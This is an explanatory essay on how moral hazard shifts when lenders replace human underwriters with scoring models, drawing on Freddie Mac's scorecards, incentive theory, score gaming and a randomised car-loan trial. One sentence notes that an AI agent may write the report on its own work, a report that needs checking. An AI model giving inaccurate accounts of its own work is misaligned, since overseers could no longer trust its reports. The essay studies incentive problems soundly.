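# Where moral hazard moves when a human decision maker is replaced by a model

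## The claim that models remove incentive problems, and the parties involved

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or to report less truthfully, because someone else bears the loss and cannot see what happened. A man who rents a car with full insurance will drive it down a potholed track that he would avoid in his own car. The rental company pays to repair the suspension and never learns which road he took. The term comes from insurance, but economists now use it wherever one party acts and another bears the loss. It is common in lending, where a loan officer can earn a commission this month on a loan that fails three years later, and the bank loses the money.

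Many organisations have handed such judgments to models, which are formulas or computer programs that turn data about a person or a firm into a score or a decision. They do this largely to save time and money, but partly because they believe that removing the human judge also removes the incentive problems. Lending is well suited to testing that belief because lenders have been replacing human judgment for decades and keep records of loans that go wrong.

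Honest error and discrimination can look like moral hazard in a loan file. An officer may mistype an income of 2,600 as 2,900, or 2,900 as 2,600, so honest errors occur in both directions. Misreporting, which here means supplying false, selective or adjusted information to or about a model, tends to favor the person who does it. Discrimination means treating applicants worse because of the group they belong to. An officer with his own savings at stake can still discriminate, and a model fitted to his past decisions can continue the pattern even if nobody gains from it. Making the person who acts bear the loss is therefore a remedy for moral hazard, but it does not reliably prevent error or discrimination. These categories can overlap. If a clerk stops double-checking because the bank will pay for mistakes, the errors that follow result from moral hazard.

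### The claim in its strongest form

A human judge can earn a bonus on volume, take a bribe or give way to a threat, and a model can do none of these. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an unusually strong version of this claim in September 2025, when he announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and award all public tenders. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025) described Diella as impervious to bribes, threats and attempts to curry favour. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025) quoted Rama's argument that "she has no personal interests, she has no cousins".

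Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, note that loan officers lend the bank's capital and not their own, so an officer with discretion can tilt a decision for private benefit. If the decision depends only on recorded facts and a fixed formula, the officer can no longer tilt it by choosing which facts count or how much they weigh. The bank loses whatever the officer knew about the customer but didn't record. That loss looks small, because in most of the studies that Liberti and Petersen survey, officers' use of discretion did little or nothing to improve the quality of lending. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, call it common wisdom that such a system makes lending "objective" and eliminates cronyism. They then test the idea at a European bank whose officers could re-enter an applicant's data.

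The argument is sound, but it covers only the person who used to decide. People still supply the data, write the formula and choose the cutoff for approval. Liberti and Petersen likewise caution that a transparent rule based on numbers works only if manipulating the numbers is costly enough relative to the value of the preferred outcome.

Albanian critics raised a similar objection to Diella. The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi told Arab News that if a corrupt system supplies manipulated data, the software "will merely legitimize old corruption". IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since charged the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella, accusing senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group. As of August 2026 the case had produced no indictments, and the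 tenders in question did not include Diella's development. It is also unclear whether the software decides anything yet. An IT expert told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. The affair is therefore not evidence of how a fully automated tender would turn out. It does illustrate the gap in Rama's argument, since a system without interests still has builders and operators who may have them.

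### Hard information and the rise of the scoring model

Hard information is information that people can write down and pass on, such as an income or a credit score. Soft information is difficult to document or verify, such as an officer's impression that an applicant is honest. Liberti and Petersen treat these as the ends of a continuum, and they warn that a number is not automatically hard information. If a bank asks its officers to grade honesty from one to five, the grades are hard information only if a three means the same thing to every officer. Hard information can also be false, since an invented salary is as easy to store and transmit as a real one.

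Hard information keeps its meaning when it is passed on, so the person who collects it need not be the person who decides. American firms relied on this in the nineteenth century, when they began selling to distant customers they had never met. Agencies such as the Mercantile Agency, founded in 1841, gathered facts and gossip from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and condensed them into ratings, one for net worth and another for ability and willingness to repay. Subscribers could pay extra to read the full reports at the agency's office. Those reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings did, so the ratings had lost some useful information.

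*Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) dates statistical credit scoring back to at least the 1970s. The first modern version of the FICO score, a single number computed from a person's credit record, appeared in 1989. Mortgage lenders hesitated to use it because a mortgage is secured by a house, and they doubted that a history of card payments would predict much. Their early attempts at automated underwriting, in which a computer system accepts, rejects or prices a loan or an insurance policy, mostly imitated human underwriters. In 1993 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, introduced CLUES, a system whose rules its developers had drawn from watching expert underwriters. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes the main aim as more loans per employee.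 Such systems were fast and consistent, but they copied judgments that nobody had shown to be good. Mortgage defaults are rare, and an individual underwriter sees too few of them to learn which combinations of risks are dangerous.

Estimating default risk from large files of past loans won out over other approaches. Freddie Mac led the way. It and Fannie Mae are the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In July 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to lenders recommending a basic review for borrowers with a FICO score above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and particular caution below 620. These numbers are cut-offs, meaning scores or ratios at which the decision or, as here, the handling of the file changes.

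A one-page scorecard that Freddie Mac issued in the same period shows why cut-offs matter for incentives. It assigned risk units to each feature of an application, and a loan with more than 15 units fell outside the standard. Foote and colleagues work through a hypothetical borrower with almost no down payment (13 units), loan payments that take half of income (18) and an adjustable interest rate (6). An excellent credit score takes off 16 units and five months of savings take off another 6, so the total is

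13 + 18 + 6 − 16 − 6 = 15,

and the loan just passes. With only two or three months of savings there would be no deduction for them, and the total would be 21. Anyone who profits from this loan has a strong reason to find a few more months of savings. For a file that stands at 5 units the same discovery would be worth nothing. If the reward instead rose smoothly with the score, a small misstatement would bring only a small gain, anywhere on the scale.

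The scorecard also predicted foreclosures better than human underwriters did. After buying about 1,000 loans from one lender, Freddie Mac ran 700 of them through the scorecard in a few hours, then had underwriters re-examine all 1,000, which took six months. Each method judged about half of its loans fit to buy, but the two approved different loans. Over the next three years, the foreclosure rate was almost three times as high among loans the scorecard had rejected as among those it had approved. Loans the underwriters had rejected performed almost exactly like those they had approved.

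Freddie Mac's back-test, which compared forecasts with what later happened, is the best single argument for using models. It does not bear directly on moral hazard, though, because Freddie Mac scored files that already existed. The test measured how well each method evaluated a fixed set of data, not how the data would change once everyone involved knew that the score would decide the sale.

By 1995 both companies had turned their rules into software that lenders could run. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start, while early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter automated the company's existing manual rules. Lenders were slow to adopt either system, and in the first half of 1997 fewer than a quarter of eligible loans went through them. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that by 2023 the two systems handled around two thirds of all new US mortgages, including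 many that lenders never sold to either company.

### One loan, followed twice

An early article promoting automated underwriting, quoted by Foote and colleagues, describes a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a house for $105,500. The payments would have been roughly $700 a month, nearly 45 percent of her income. Nothing suggests that her application contained false information. Many lenders would have refused the application, but the software approved it.

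When a human underwriter decided on a loan around 1990, the applicant stated her income and supplied papers to support it, and a loan officer or an independent broker put the file together. These were the data suppliers, the people who provide or enter the information behind a decision. The underwriter compared the file with written guidelines, which typically capped debt payments at 36 percent of income. If the file failed, she could refuse the loan or look for something that offset the weakness, such as a large down payment or a spotless credit history. This discretion let her use soft information, but it also gave a colleague who wanted his commission a chance to pressure her. If the lender kept the loan, it was the loss bearer, the party that pays when the decision turns out wrong, and the conflict of interest was between the lender and its own staff.

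On the automated route the same people collect the same facts, but the loan officer types them into Loan Prospector, which returns "accept" or "caution". Each submission of an application's data to a scoring model is a scoring trial. Freddie Mac is the model builder, the party that designs, fits, tests and supplies the model. The deployer puts a model to use, sets its cut-off and acts on its output. Here the lender and Freddie Mac share that role, because the lender runs the program and makes the loan, but Freddie Mac has fixed the cut-off inside software whose rules the lender cannot inspect. An "accept" means that Freddie Mac will buy the loan without further analysis. A "caution" sends the file back to a human underwriter, who can still find it eligible, so people still help decide the borderline cases.

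Securitization changes who pays for lending mistakes. A buyer such as Freddie Mac or an investment bank pools thousands of loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. The original lender gets its money back at once and can lend it again. Losses fall on the investors, or on a guarantor if one has promised to cover them, as Freddie Mac does for the pools it issues. The arrangement depends on hard information, because distant investors have no use for a loan officer's impression of the applicant. Liberti and Petersen add that if lenders chose which loans to sell using information they could not pass on, buyers would have reason to be suspicious and the market could break down.

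| | Human underwriter, loan kept | Automated underwriting, loan sold |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Applicant, broker, loan officer | Applicant, broker, loan officer |
| Who built the model | Nobody; lenders, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote guidelines | Freddie Mac |
| Who sets the cut-off | The guidelines, with exceptions by the underwriter | Freddie Mac |
| Who earns money when the loan goes through | Broker, loan officer, lender | Broker, loan officer, lender, Freddie Mac |
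| Who bears the loss | The lender | Freddie Mac as guarantor, with taxpayers behind it; in pools without a guarantee, investors |

The people who supply the data, in the top row, are the same in both columns, and most of them still earn more when the loan goes through. If anything, their position becomes simpler. Inderst (2009), in *Loan Origination under Soft- and Hard-Information Lending*, describes a loan officer whose part in the approval has shrunk to entering data and who is otherwise now a salesperson. According to the US Department of Labor, which he quotes, most loan officers earn commission on the number of loans they bring in.

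The bottom row changes because the lender sells its loans, not because it automates underwriting. A lender can automate and keep its loans, or sell loans that people have underwritten, and when a study observes both changes at once, it is hard to tell which did the damage. Freddie Mac both built the model and guaranteed the loans, so it had good reason to want accurate scores. A company that sells a scoring model for a fee and carries none of the losses has less reason to. A scorecard has no hidden conduct to check, but an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, may also write the report on its own work, and that report needs checking, as the other parties' reports do.

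### What would count as an answer

When a model replaces a human decision maker, moral hazard may disappear, shrink, move to another party or grow, and each outcome would leave different evidence.

If moral hazard disappears, the data that people enter should agree with outside records, such as tax returns and sale prices, as well near the cut-off as far from it. Loans from officers on commission should default no more often than other loans with the same score. If moral hazard only shrinks, some of these discrepancies and extra defaults will persist but cost less than human discretion did. Showing that reduction requires a human baseline, which is scarce because most lenders switched without keeping a comparison group. A randomised trial in car lending, with people underwriting some applications and a program underwriting others, can provide one.

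Showing that moral hazard has moved requires evidence that the switch to a model reduced abuse by the former decision maker and increased misreporting by someone else. Finding that brokers inflate incomes under automated underwriting is not enough, since they may have inflated them just as much when people read the files. Misreporting that clusters at a cut-off, and moves with the cut-off when the deployer changes it, would be much stronger evidence because it links the misreporting to the model's rule.

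Moral hazard has grown if hidden conduct costs more in total than it did under human decision makers. This could happen because one formula may serve thousands of branches, so a trick that works in one works in all of them, and because a buyer may stop reading files that carry an "accept". A rise in defaults would not prove it, since lenders that trust a model tend to approve more people. The 2000 version of Loan Prospector accepted 87 percent of the loans in Freddie Mac's old test sample, while the 1995 version had accepted 45 percent. A fall in house prices also pushes honest borrowers into default. Evidence of growth would be extra defaults among loans with the same recorded data, concentrated where somebody gained from a false record.

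Few sources of evidence show what every party did. A bank's log can show what its officers typed but not whether the applicant lied to them. Comparing loan files with tax records can expose a false income without revealing who made it up. In a study of only the former decision maker, the hazard would seem to have disappeared even if all of it had moved to the broker.

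## What economic theory predicts when discretion is taken away

Before automated underwriting, a loan officer usually both found borrowers and judged whether they would repay. His bank could count his new loans each month, but it might wait years to learn how well he had judged the borrowers, and even then a recession could explain the losses. Economic models of such jobs imply that a bank has reason to give the judging to a formula even if the formula predicts default no better than he does. They also imply that a false entry in a loan file becomes more valuable once the formula decides.

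### Separating selling from judging

Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties as well as how hard they work. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some will also corrupt the data they supply for their own evaluation. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

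In the formal model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of each. If an hour on either task is equally tiring, the worker shifts effort toward the better-paid one. The employer would like to reward both, but rewarding a noisy measure makes the worker's income depend partly on luck. A risk-averse worker wants compensation for that, equal to ½ra²σ², where r is the worker's aversion to risk, a is the rate of pay on the measure and σ² is the variance of the noise. If one task is almost impossible to measure, its rate of pay has to be close to zero. The rate on the other task must then also be low, or the worker will abandon the hard-to-measure one. If that task can't be measured at all, a fixed wage is best.

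For a loan officer who both sells loans and judges applicants, this means little or no commission, but officers who earn no commission may not sell much. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, even if the two are equally talented, and to tie the first worker's pay more strongly to results. A bank that installs a scoring model divides the work in much the same way, by moving the assessment of applicants from the officer to software.

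Large banks have a further reason to prefer facts that can be recorded on a form. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, imagines a loan officer in Little Rock who works to learn which local business owners are honest and prudent. If he runs his own small bank, he can lend based on what he has learned. If he works for a large one, headquarters may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut his funds. His knowledge is then useless, because he can't prove any of it to his superiors.

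In Stein's model, each manager has two projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose a good project returns 10 on one unit of capital and 16 on two, while a bad one returns 4 on one unit. A manager with two units who knows nothing about the projects puts one into each and expects 14. A manager who knows which projects are good puts both units into the good one whenever the other is bad, and expects 15. Research is therefore worth 1 to him, but only if he has capital to invest. The more often headquarters takes his capital away, the less research he will do.

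Hard information can reverse this. An officer who can document good prospects wins more capital for his branch, so he may work harder than an independent banker would. Stein calls such managers advocates for their units, and predicts that they will put too much effort into writing reports and too little into learning things that can't be put in a report. In his model hard information is verifiable, so an advocate cannot invent it. In practice, an officer who enters an income that nobody will check has the same motive and can invent the figure.

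### The loan officer as salesperson

Inderst builds the two tasks into a model of commercial lending. The officer spends effort finding an applicant and then privately learns something about the applicant's quality. The bank pays him a base wage whether or not he makes a loan, and a fee if he does. It withholds both if a review shows that the loan is going bad.

Suppose the base wage is 1,000, the applicant has a 40 percent chance of defaulting, and a review detects a coming default half the time. An officer who approves the loan then has a 20 percent chance of losing all his pay. With a fee of 200, his expected pay from approving is 0.8 × 1,200 = 960, so he refuses the loan and keeps his 1,000. With a fee of 300, it is 0.8 × 1,300 = 1,040, so he approves the same applicant. A bank that wants more selling must therefore raise the base wage along with the fee, review more loans, or accept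 worse ones. In Inderst's model, the most profitable policy always lets officers approve some borderline applicants on whom the bank expects to lose money, because preventing this would cost more in wages.

When a scoring model makes the decision, the bank doesn't need to pay the officer a base wage to keep him honest about the applicant. In the simplest version of the economic model, that wage falls to zero and the fee only compensates him for his effort. If each attempt to find a customer takes effort worth 60 to him, half of his attempts produce an application and the formula accepts 60 percent of applications, a fee of 200 per accepted application is exactly enough, since 0.5 × 0.6 × 200 = 60. A larger fee would make him look harder for customers but could not make the formula more lenient, so in this sense his pay can safely depend on volume.

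A bank that takes away a loan officer's discretion loses the officer's private knowledge, so it gains only if the change saves more than that knowledge was worth. Competition makes the change more attractive because applicants become harder to find and selling to them matters more. *Loan Prospecting* (Heider and Inderst 2012) likewise finds that banks under competitive pressure may disregard soft information and turn their officers into salespeople whose pay rises steeply with loan volume. The change is also more attractive to a bank that resells its loans. Buyers can't see how strictly officers apply their private judgment, so they offer less for those loans, but they can rely on a formula that leaves officers no discretion.

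Inderst's example from practice is Wells Fargo, which sent its small-business lenders out with laptops. The lenders entered a borrower's details and could often approve the loan on the spot. The bank later paid community banks a fee for each loan they originated through its system.

The argument depends on the entries being true, but the officer still types them in, and his pay now depends more heavily on the result. Inderst concedes in a footnote that people may leave verifiable information unverified, and that officers may then be tempted to collude with borrowers. He also says he did not design the model to describe mortgage lending.

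### What a false entry is worth

Suppose that a broker will earn a bonus of 100 if an application succeeds, and that it will fail unless he overstates the applicant's income. The lender inspects 2 percent of files closely enough to discover the lie, and the penalty is 2,000. Lying then has an expected cost of

0.02 × 2,000 = 40,

so the broker gains 60 on average by misreporting. To make honesty pay, the lender would have to inspect more than 5 percent of files or raise the penalty above 5,000. Many people would tell the truth anyway, out of conscience or fear for their reputation. But lenders that pay by volume may attract and keep the ones who wouldn't.

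Automation tends to raise the bonus if lenders follow the economic models and link pay more closely to volume. It can raise or lower the chance of inspection. An underwriter who read every file might have noticed that a cleaner's stated salary was implausible, but nobody may look once the software has returned an "accept". If the bonus rises to 200 and the chance of inspection falls to 1 percent, the expected cost of lying drops to 20 and the penalty needed to deter the lie rises from 5,000 to 20,000. The same software could instead compare every stated salary with payroll records. If it caught one false figure in ten, the original penalty would carry an expected cost of 200, and a bonus of 100 would no longer justify the risk. The penalty depends on contracts, licensing rules and courts, which installing a scoring model does not change.

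The calculation assumes that the lie will turn a refusal into an approval, but the broker can't be sure of that with a human underwriter. If he thinks that reporting a higher income has a 30 percent chance of changing her mind, the lie is worth only 30 to him, less than its expected cost of 40. A fixed formula can remove this uncertainty. If the broker knows the cut-off, or can find it by repeated scoring trials, he knows whether a file needs a lie, how large the lie must be and whether it will work. Automation can therefore make misreporting more attractive even when the bonus, the chance of inspection and the penalty all stay the same.

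### Scores that people can game

A lender that expects people to adjust their data can also rely less on the data they can easily change. People can make these changes without lying. For example, a consumer who spreads her spending over several credit cards uses a smaller share of her credit limits, which can improve her FICO score without making her any more likely to repay. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how much weight a score should give such data.

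Let t be an applicant's true quality and g her gaming ability, meaning how cheaply she can inflate the figure that the lender sees. The lender's estimate of her quality rises by w for each point on that figure. In the model, inflating the figure by d points costs her d²/(2g). She continues until one more point costs as much as it brings in, which happens when d = wg. The lender therefore sees

x = t + wg.

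Gaming harms accuracy because applicants differ in their ability to game. If they all had the same ability, the lender could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every figure. Suppose one applicant has a quality of 10 and no gaming ability, and another has a quality of 8 and a gaming ability of 4. With a weight of 0.25, their figures are 10 and 9, which is the right order. With a weight of 0.5, both figures are 10. With a weight of 1, the weaker applicant's figure is 12 and the stronger applicant's is still 10.

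To find the best weight for a whole population, suppose that gaming ability has twice the variance of true quality and is unrelated to it. The lender estimates quality as wx plus a constant, which it chooses so that the estimates are right on average. Apart from that constant, the estimate misses an applicant's true quality by w²g − (1−w)t. Measured in units of the variance of t, the mean squared error is

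(1−w)² + 2w⁴.

The (1−w)² comes from making too little use of true differences, and the 2w⁴ comes from gaming.

| Weight on the data | How the lender arrives at it | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the data and treats everyone as average | 1.00 |
| 1 | Fits the score to data from before anyone gamed it | 2.00 |
| About 0.59 | Keeps refitting until the weight stops changing | 0.41 |
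| 0.5 | Commits to a weight in advance, allowing for gaming | 0.375 |

A lender that fits its score to old records gives the figure a weight of 1, because in those records it equals true quality. Once applicants respond to the score, the lender's errors are twice as large as if it had ignored the data. A back-test on old files, such as Freddie Mac's, would not reveal the problem.

The lender will eventually notice and refit the score. The new data support a weight of only one third, so applicants game the score less, and the next refit gives a weight of 0.82. The weight oscillates before settling near 0.59, the solution to w = 1/(1 + 2w²), where refitting on the data applicants produce in response gives the same weight again. By then most of the damage is gone, and the gamed score is much better than no score.

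A weight of 0.5 does slightly better still, but only if the lender commits to it. At 0.5 applicants game so little that a weight of about 0.67 would fit the data best. If the lender raises the weight, applicants learn to expect it and the advantage disappears. Frankel and Kartik add that a bank in a competitive market can't easily keep the lower weight, because making less than full use of the data puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Competition therefore leads to the self-consistent weight. In this example, commitment reduces the remaining error by about 9 percent, much less than the lender gains by allowing for gaming in the first place. With other variances the figures would differ, but in their model the best weight is always below the self-consistent one.

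Separating the model builder from the lender can make commitment easier. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019), a company such as FICO observes several features of a person and passes only a score to the lender. The best score underweights some features to discourage gaming and overweights others to stay right on average. The lender would undo this if it saw the separate features, but it can't recover them from a single number. Gaming destroys the most information when the lender sees everything and decides freely, less when it sees only a score, and the least when it can commit to a decision rule. Ball also cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule that accounted for gaming outperformed one that ignored it.

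Other designs add noise to the measurement. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Perez-Richet and Skreta on the benefits of noisy tests when the people being tested can manipulate them. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) finds that making a measure somewhat harder to game can increase gaming if the measure sets a price, such as the terms of a loan, and gaming accounts for most of the variation in it. The market's trust in the measure then rises faster than the opportunity to game it falls. This does not happen when the measure only ranks people for a fixed number of places.

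Frankel and Kartik assume that the lender's response rises smoothly with the data, and Ball focuses on scores that do the same. A cut-off concentrates the reward at one point, as Freddie Mac's limit of 15 risk units did, so their models are more useful for predicting how much accuracy a score loses than where in the distribution people will cheat. Both also assume that the designer wants accurate decisions, which may not be true of a lender that sells its loans and bears none of the losses.

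### Paying for effort that the buyer cannot see

The model builder can take less care too. In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) consider a hospital that buys a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) to decide which patients to admit. The builder can save money by labelling only part of the training data, buying cheap labels or leaving errors in. The hospital sees the finished classifier but not the work behind it. If the classifier is 74 percent accurate on a test, the builder may have worked hard and been unlucky with its data, or it may have done very little.

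A flat fee, however large, gives the provider no reason to do more than the minimum, so the buyer has to link payment to performance on test cases the provider has not seen. Saig and colleagues show that, under plausible conditions on how accuracy improves with more data, the best contract for a buyer with a fixed budget pays the full amount if the classifier reaches a set accuracy and nothing otherwise. Paying in proportion to accuracy gets less from the same budget.

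Suppose that a careless job costs the provider 10 and a careful one costs 45. The careful classifier passes the test 90 percent of the time and the careless one 40 percent. Careful work costs an extra 35 and raises the chance of payment by 50 percentage points, so the payment must be at least

35 / 0.5 = 70.

Now suppose the buyer uses more test cases and the pass rates become 95 and 25 percent. The payment can fall to 35 / 0.7 = 50. The larger test saves money because the result depends less on luck. In experiments with recorded learning curves, which show how accuracy grows with the amount of training data, Saig and colleagues found that larger test sets reduced the budget a buyer needed, though that budget still exceeded the cost of the training.

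The required accuracy must be realistic. When the simulated buyers even slightly overestimated the accuracy the provider could achieve, the provider's best response was to train on the smallest dataset available, since using more data was unlikely to earn the payment. Underestimating the achievable accuracy did much less harm.

A credit score is harder to test than an image classifier. Nobody can check its predictions until borrowers repay or default, so a buyer in a hurry will test it on old loans. The provider could then earn full payment for accuracy on files that nobody had reason to distort, and the score could fail once brokers learned how it worked. The contract also depends on the buyer wanting accuracy, and a buyer that passes its losses to investors has less reason to pay for a demanding test.

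### Predictions that evidence can check

The economic models predict that when a bank takes the approval decision away from its officers, they will abuse their discretion less and their pay will depend more on volume. If their pay does change this way, false entries should become more common wherever officers or brokers supply the data and few people check it. More inspection or a smaller bonus should reduce them. If false entries are just as common where nobody gains from an approval, honest error is a better explanation than incentives.

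False entries should also cluster at the cut-off and move when it moves, and a record of repeated scoring trials could show how officers arrived at them. An officer who corrects honest mistakes should change figures in both directions and has no reason to stop once the application passes, but one who wants an approval will mostly change figures in the applicant's favor and stop when the screen shows "accept".

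The theory of manipulable data implies that a fact about applicants will predict default less accurately after lenders start to rely on it. The decline should be largest for facts that some applicants can change much more easily than others can, such as a stated income or a savings balance that a relative can top up for a month. The length of a credit history should lose less of its predictive power. A recession can raise defaults generally, but it would not by itself explain why the easily changed facts lose more predictive power than others.

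Economic theory predicts that model builders who earn a flat fee or a fee per sale will invest less in accuracy than those who bear losses or must pass a demanding test. It also predicts that models will perform better in the tests that determine their builders' pay than in later use.

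## Trials that compare human and automated underwriting

In 2005, one of the largest U.S. commercial banks began paying about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division by loan volume. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) compares them with colleagues who stayed on a fixed salary. Officers in both groups had considerable freedom to judge applicants, so the comparison suggests how much damage volume pay can do when people make the decisions.

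Under the new scheme, officers received 80 percent of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar value of their loans, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of their decisions. As a safeguard, the bank paid the bonus only if reviewers found fault with no more than 5 percent of an officer's approvals.

The officers on the bonus made 31 percent more loans, their loans were 15 percent larger, and the default rate rose by 24 percent. Yet Agarwal and Ben-David found no decline in the recorded quality of the approved loans, and no change in interest rates or in the officers' own risk ratings. They conclude that officers had begun to overlook unfavorable soft information and approve anyone who looked good on paper, much as Heider and Inderst's model predicts. Management had hoped the scheme would bring in new customers, but the researchers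 detected no increase in applications.

Credit scores also stopped predicting default on loans made by officers on the bonus, but they still predicted it for the other group. Agarwal and Ben-David trace the failure to unusually large loans, for which the bank's past lending offered little guidance. A model fitted to the old records would have misjudged those loans even if every entry was true.

The bank introduced the bonus scheme for officers paid through one of two personnel computer systems left over from a merger, so assignment was not random. But the two groups' applications and loans had looked alike in the year before, which makes the comparison fairly credible. The bank kept all of these loans, so it paid for the extra defaults itself.

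### A car lender splits its applications

The New England pilot changed the officers' pay but left the decisions to them. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a trial in which a large American car lender replaced the human decision maker with a model. The trial is the best available evidence that a model can do better than a person who has something to gain from the decision.

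The lender bought its loans from car dealers. A customer picked a car and filled in a credit application at the dealership, and the dealer sent it to several lenders through an online system. Each interested lender bid by offering an interest rate and a price for the loan. The lender in the trial usually faced three to ten rival bids, and the dealer took the best bid. Over the next few days, the winning lender checked the details in the application and paid the dealer. If it couldn't confirm them, it renegotiated and paid less.

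From the end of 2012, the lender randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to either a human underwriter or a program that did all the underwriting. Neither dealers nor borrowers knew about the trial. According to Jansen and colleagues, about two million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans. The loans were subprime, meaning that the borrowers had poor credit records. Interest rates averaged about 19 percent, and more than a fifth of the borrowers defaulted.

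The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The program put a borrower's risk factors into an equation that estimated the chance of default.

Profit on the human-underwritten loans averaged 26.4 percent of what the lender had paid for them. The program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, which Jansen and colleagues report in their abstract as a 10.2 percent improvement. The default rate on the program's loans was also 1.6 percentage points (6.8 percent) lower, although their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. About two in five loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the remaining payments. These estimates matter little for the main result, since the program's advantage was 2.5 points among the nearly 19,000 loans whose full term had ended.

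The program's profit advantage was largest on the riskiest loans. In the appendix to the published paper, Jansen and colleagues report a profit gap of 5.3 percentage points for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, twice the gap for borrowers with high scores and low debts. Defenders of human underwriting had argued that people would handle difficult cases better because they could take soft information into account.

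The program might have done better because it weighed many facts consistently, because it had no commission to earn, or both. The underwriters had a conflict of interest. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter earned the per-contract commission only if the dealer accepted her bid, and a lower interest rate made that more likely.

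### The test at the 125 percent limit

Jansen and colleagues looked for the effect of this conflict around a cut-off in the lender's guidelines. The cut-off was a loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the car's value) of 125 percent, which is a $17,500 loan on a car worth $14,000. Above it, underwriters needed an exception to lend to a high-risk borrower and had to charge more, which made their bids less competitive. Just below it, they could offer the same borrower an attractive rate within the guidelines. An underwriter who wanted to win as many bids as possible would therefore favor risky borrowers just under the limit.

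Human-underwritten loans did bunch just below the limit. An earlier draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), reports that human underwriters were 6.4 times as likely as the program to accept loans there. The borrowers they accepted at that point had lower credit scores, higher debts and more past bankruptcies than those they accepted at nearby ratios.

These loans also performed badly. The table compares default rates within three years of the loan, using data from the published appendix. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from the rate for human-underwritten loans near the limit but not just under it.

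| | Just under the limit (124.5 to 125 percent) | Elsewhere between 122.5 and 127.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | +6.5 | 0 (baseline) |
| Program | −2.7 | −1.2 |

Away from the limit, default rates for the human underwriters and the program differed by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Just under the limit, they differed by about 9 points. However, Jansen and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap was wider at the limit in the first 18 months. A manager who checked the loans after a year would have seen little wrong, and the underwriter would already have collected her $41.

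Human underwriters also charged less than the program for these loans. Among loans with ratios between 124 and 126 percent, their rates were 0.44 points lower than the program's at or under the limit and 0.17 points lower above it. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the program's profit advantage at 7.5 percentage points for loans just under the limit and 2.3 points for the other loans in that range.

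A false car value could also bring a loan under the limit. Jansen and colleagues predicted each car's value from its make, model, age, mileage and remaining warranty, and found that recorded values were not unusually high just below 125 percent under either kind of underwriting. This suggests that underwriters chose risky borrowers who already fitted under the limit, or made the loan fit in some other way. But the check would miss a dealer who understated the mileage, because the prediction relies on the recorded mileage. Across the whole range around the limit, recorded values were slightly higher in the program's loans. Human underwriters may have noticed some inflated values that the program accepted, or the two may have financed different cars.

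### Why the incentive explanation is not certain

A borrower with a ratio of 125 percent is no harder to assess than one with a ratio of 126 percent, so complexity alone is unlikely to explain the jump in defaults. But Indarte notes that complexity and incentives may be connected, since complicated loans could be easier to manipulate. She suggests checking whether complex loans bunch more at the limit than simple ones, and whether the human underwriters did better than the program at maximising the underwriters' pay. If they did, their poor results for the lender would look more like self-interest than a lack of ability.

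People can do worse than a model even when they have no conflict of interest. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Miao Liu of a Chinese small-business lender. Liu found that loan officers did worse than a machine-learning model because they used fewer pieces of hard information and gave too much weight to the most conspicuous ones.

The lender's own guidelines may also have caused some of the bunching. They set one rate for everyone in a tier, and rival lenders drew their tiers differently. An underwriter who followed the guidelines would sometimes offer a risky borrower just under 125 percent a lower rate than any rival did, and so would win many such loans even if she ignored her commission. If this explains the bunching, the lender could have fixed much of the problem by replacing the tiers with a smoother price schedule and keeping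 its staff. The human underwriters offered lower rates than the program but financed about the same number of loans overall. A trial that also varied the underwriters' pay could separate the effect of the guidelines from that of commissions.

Another weakness is the lack of data on rejected applications. Only about 7 percent of applications became loans, and a loan entered the data only if the underwriter approved it and the dealer accepted the bid. Random assignment gave people and the program the same mix of applicants, so it is fair to compare their two sets of loans as a whole, but the individual borrowers are not comparable because people and the program picked different ones. Indarte would have liked to see the characteristics of rejected applicants, partly to confirm that the lender assigned applications at random.

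She also asks whether a program would do worse where soft information matters more, as it may in small-business lending, and whether competition would reduce the extra profit once many lenders had one.

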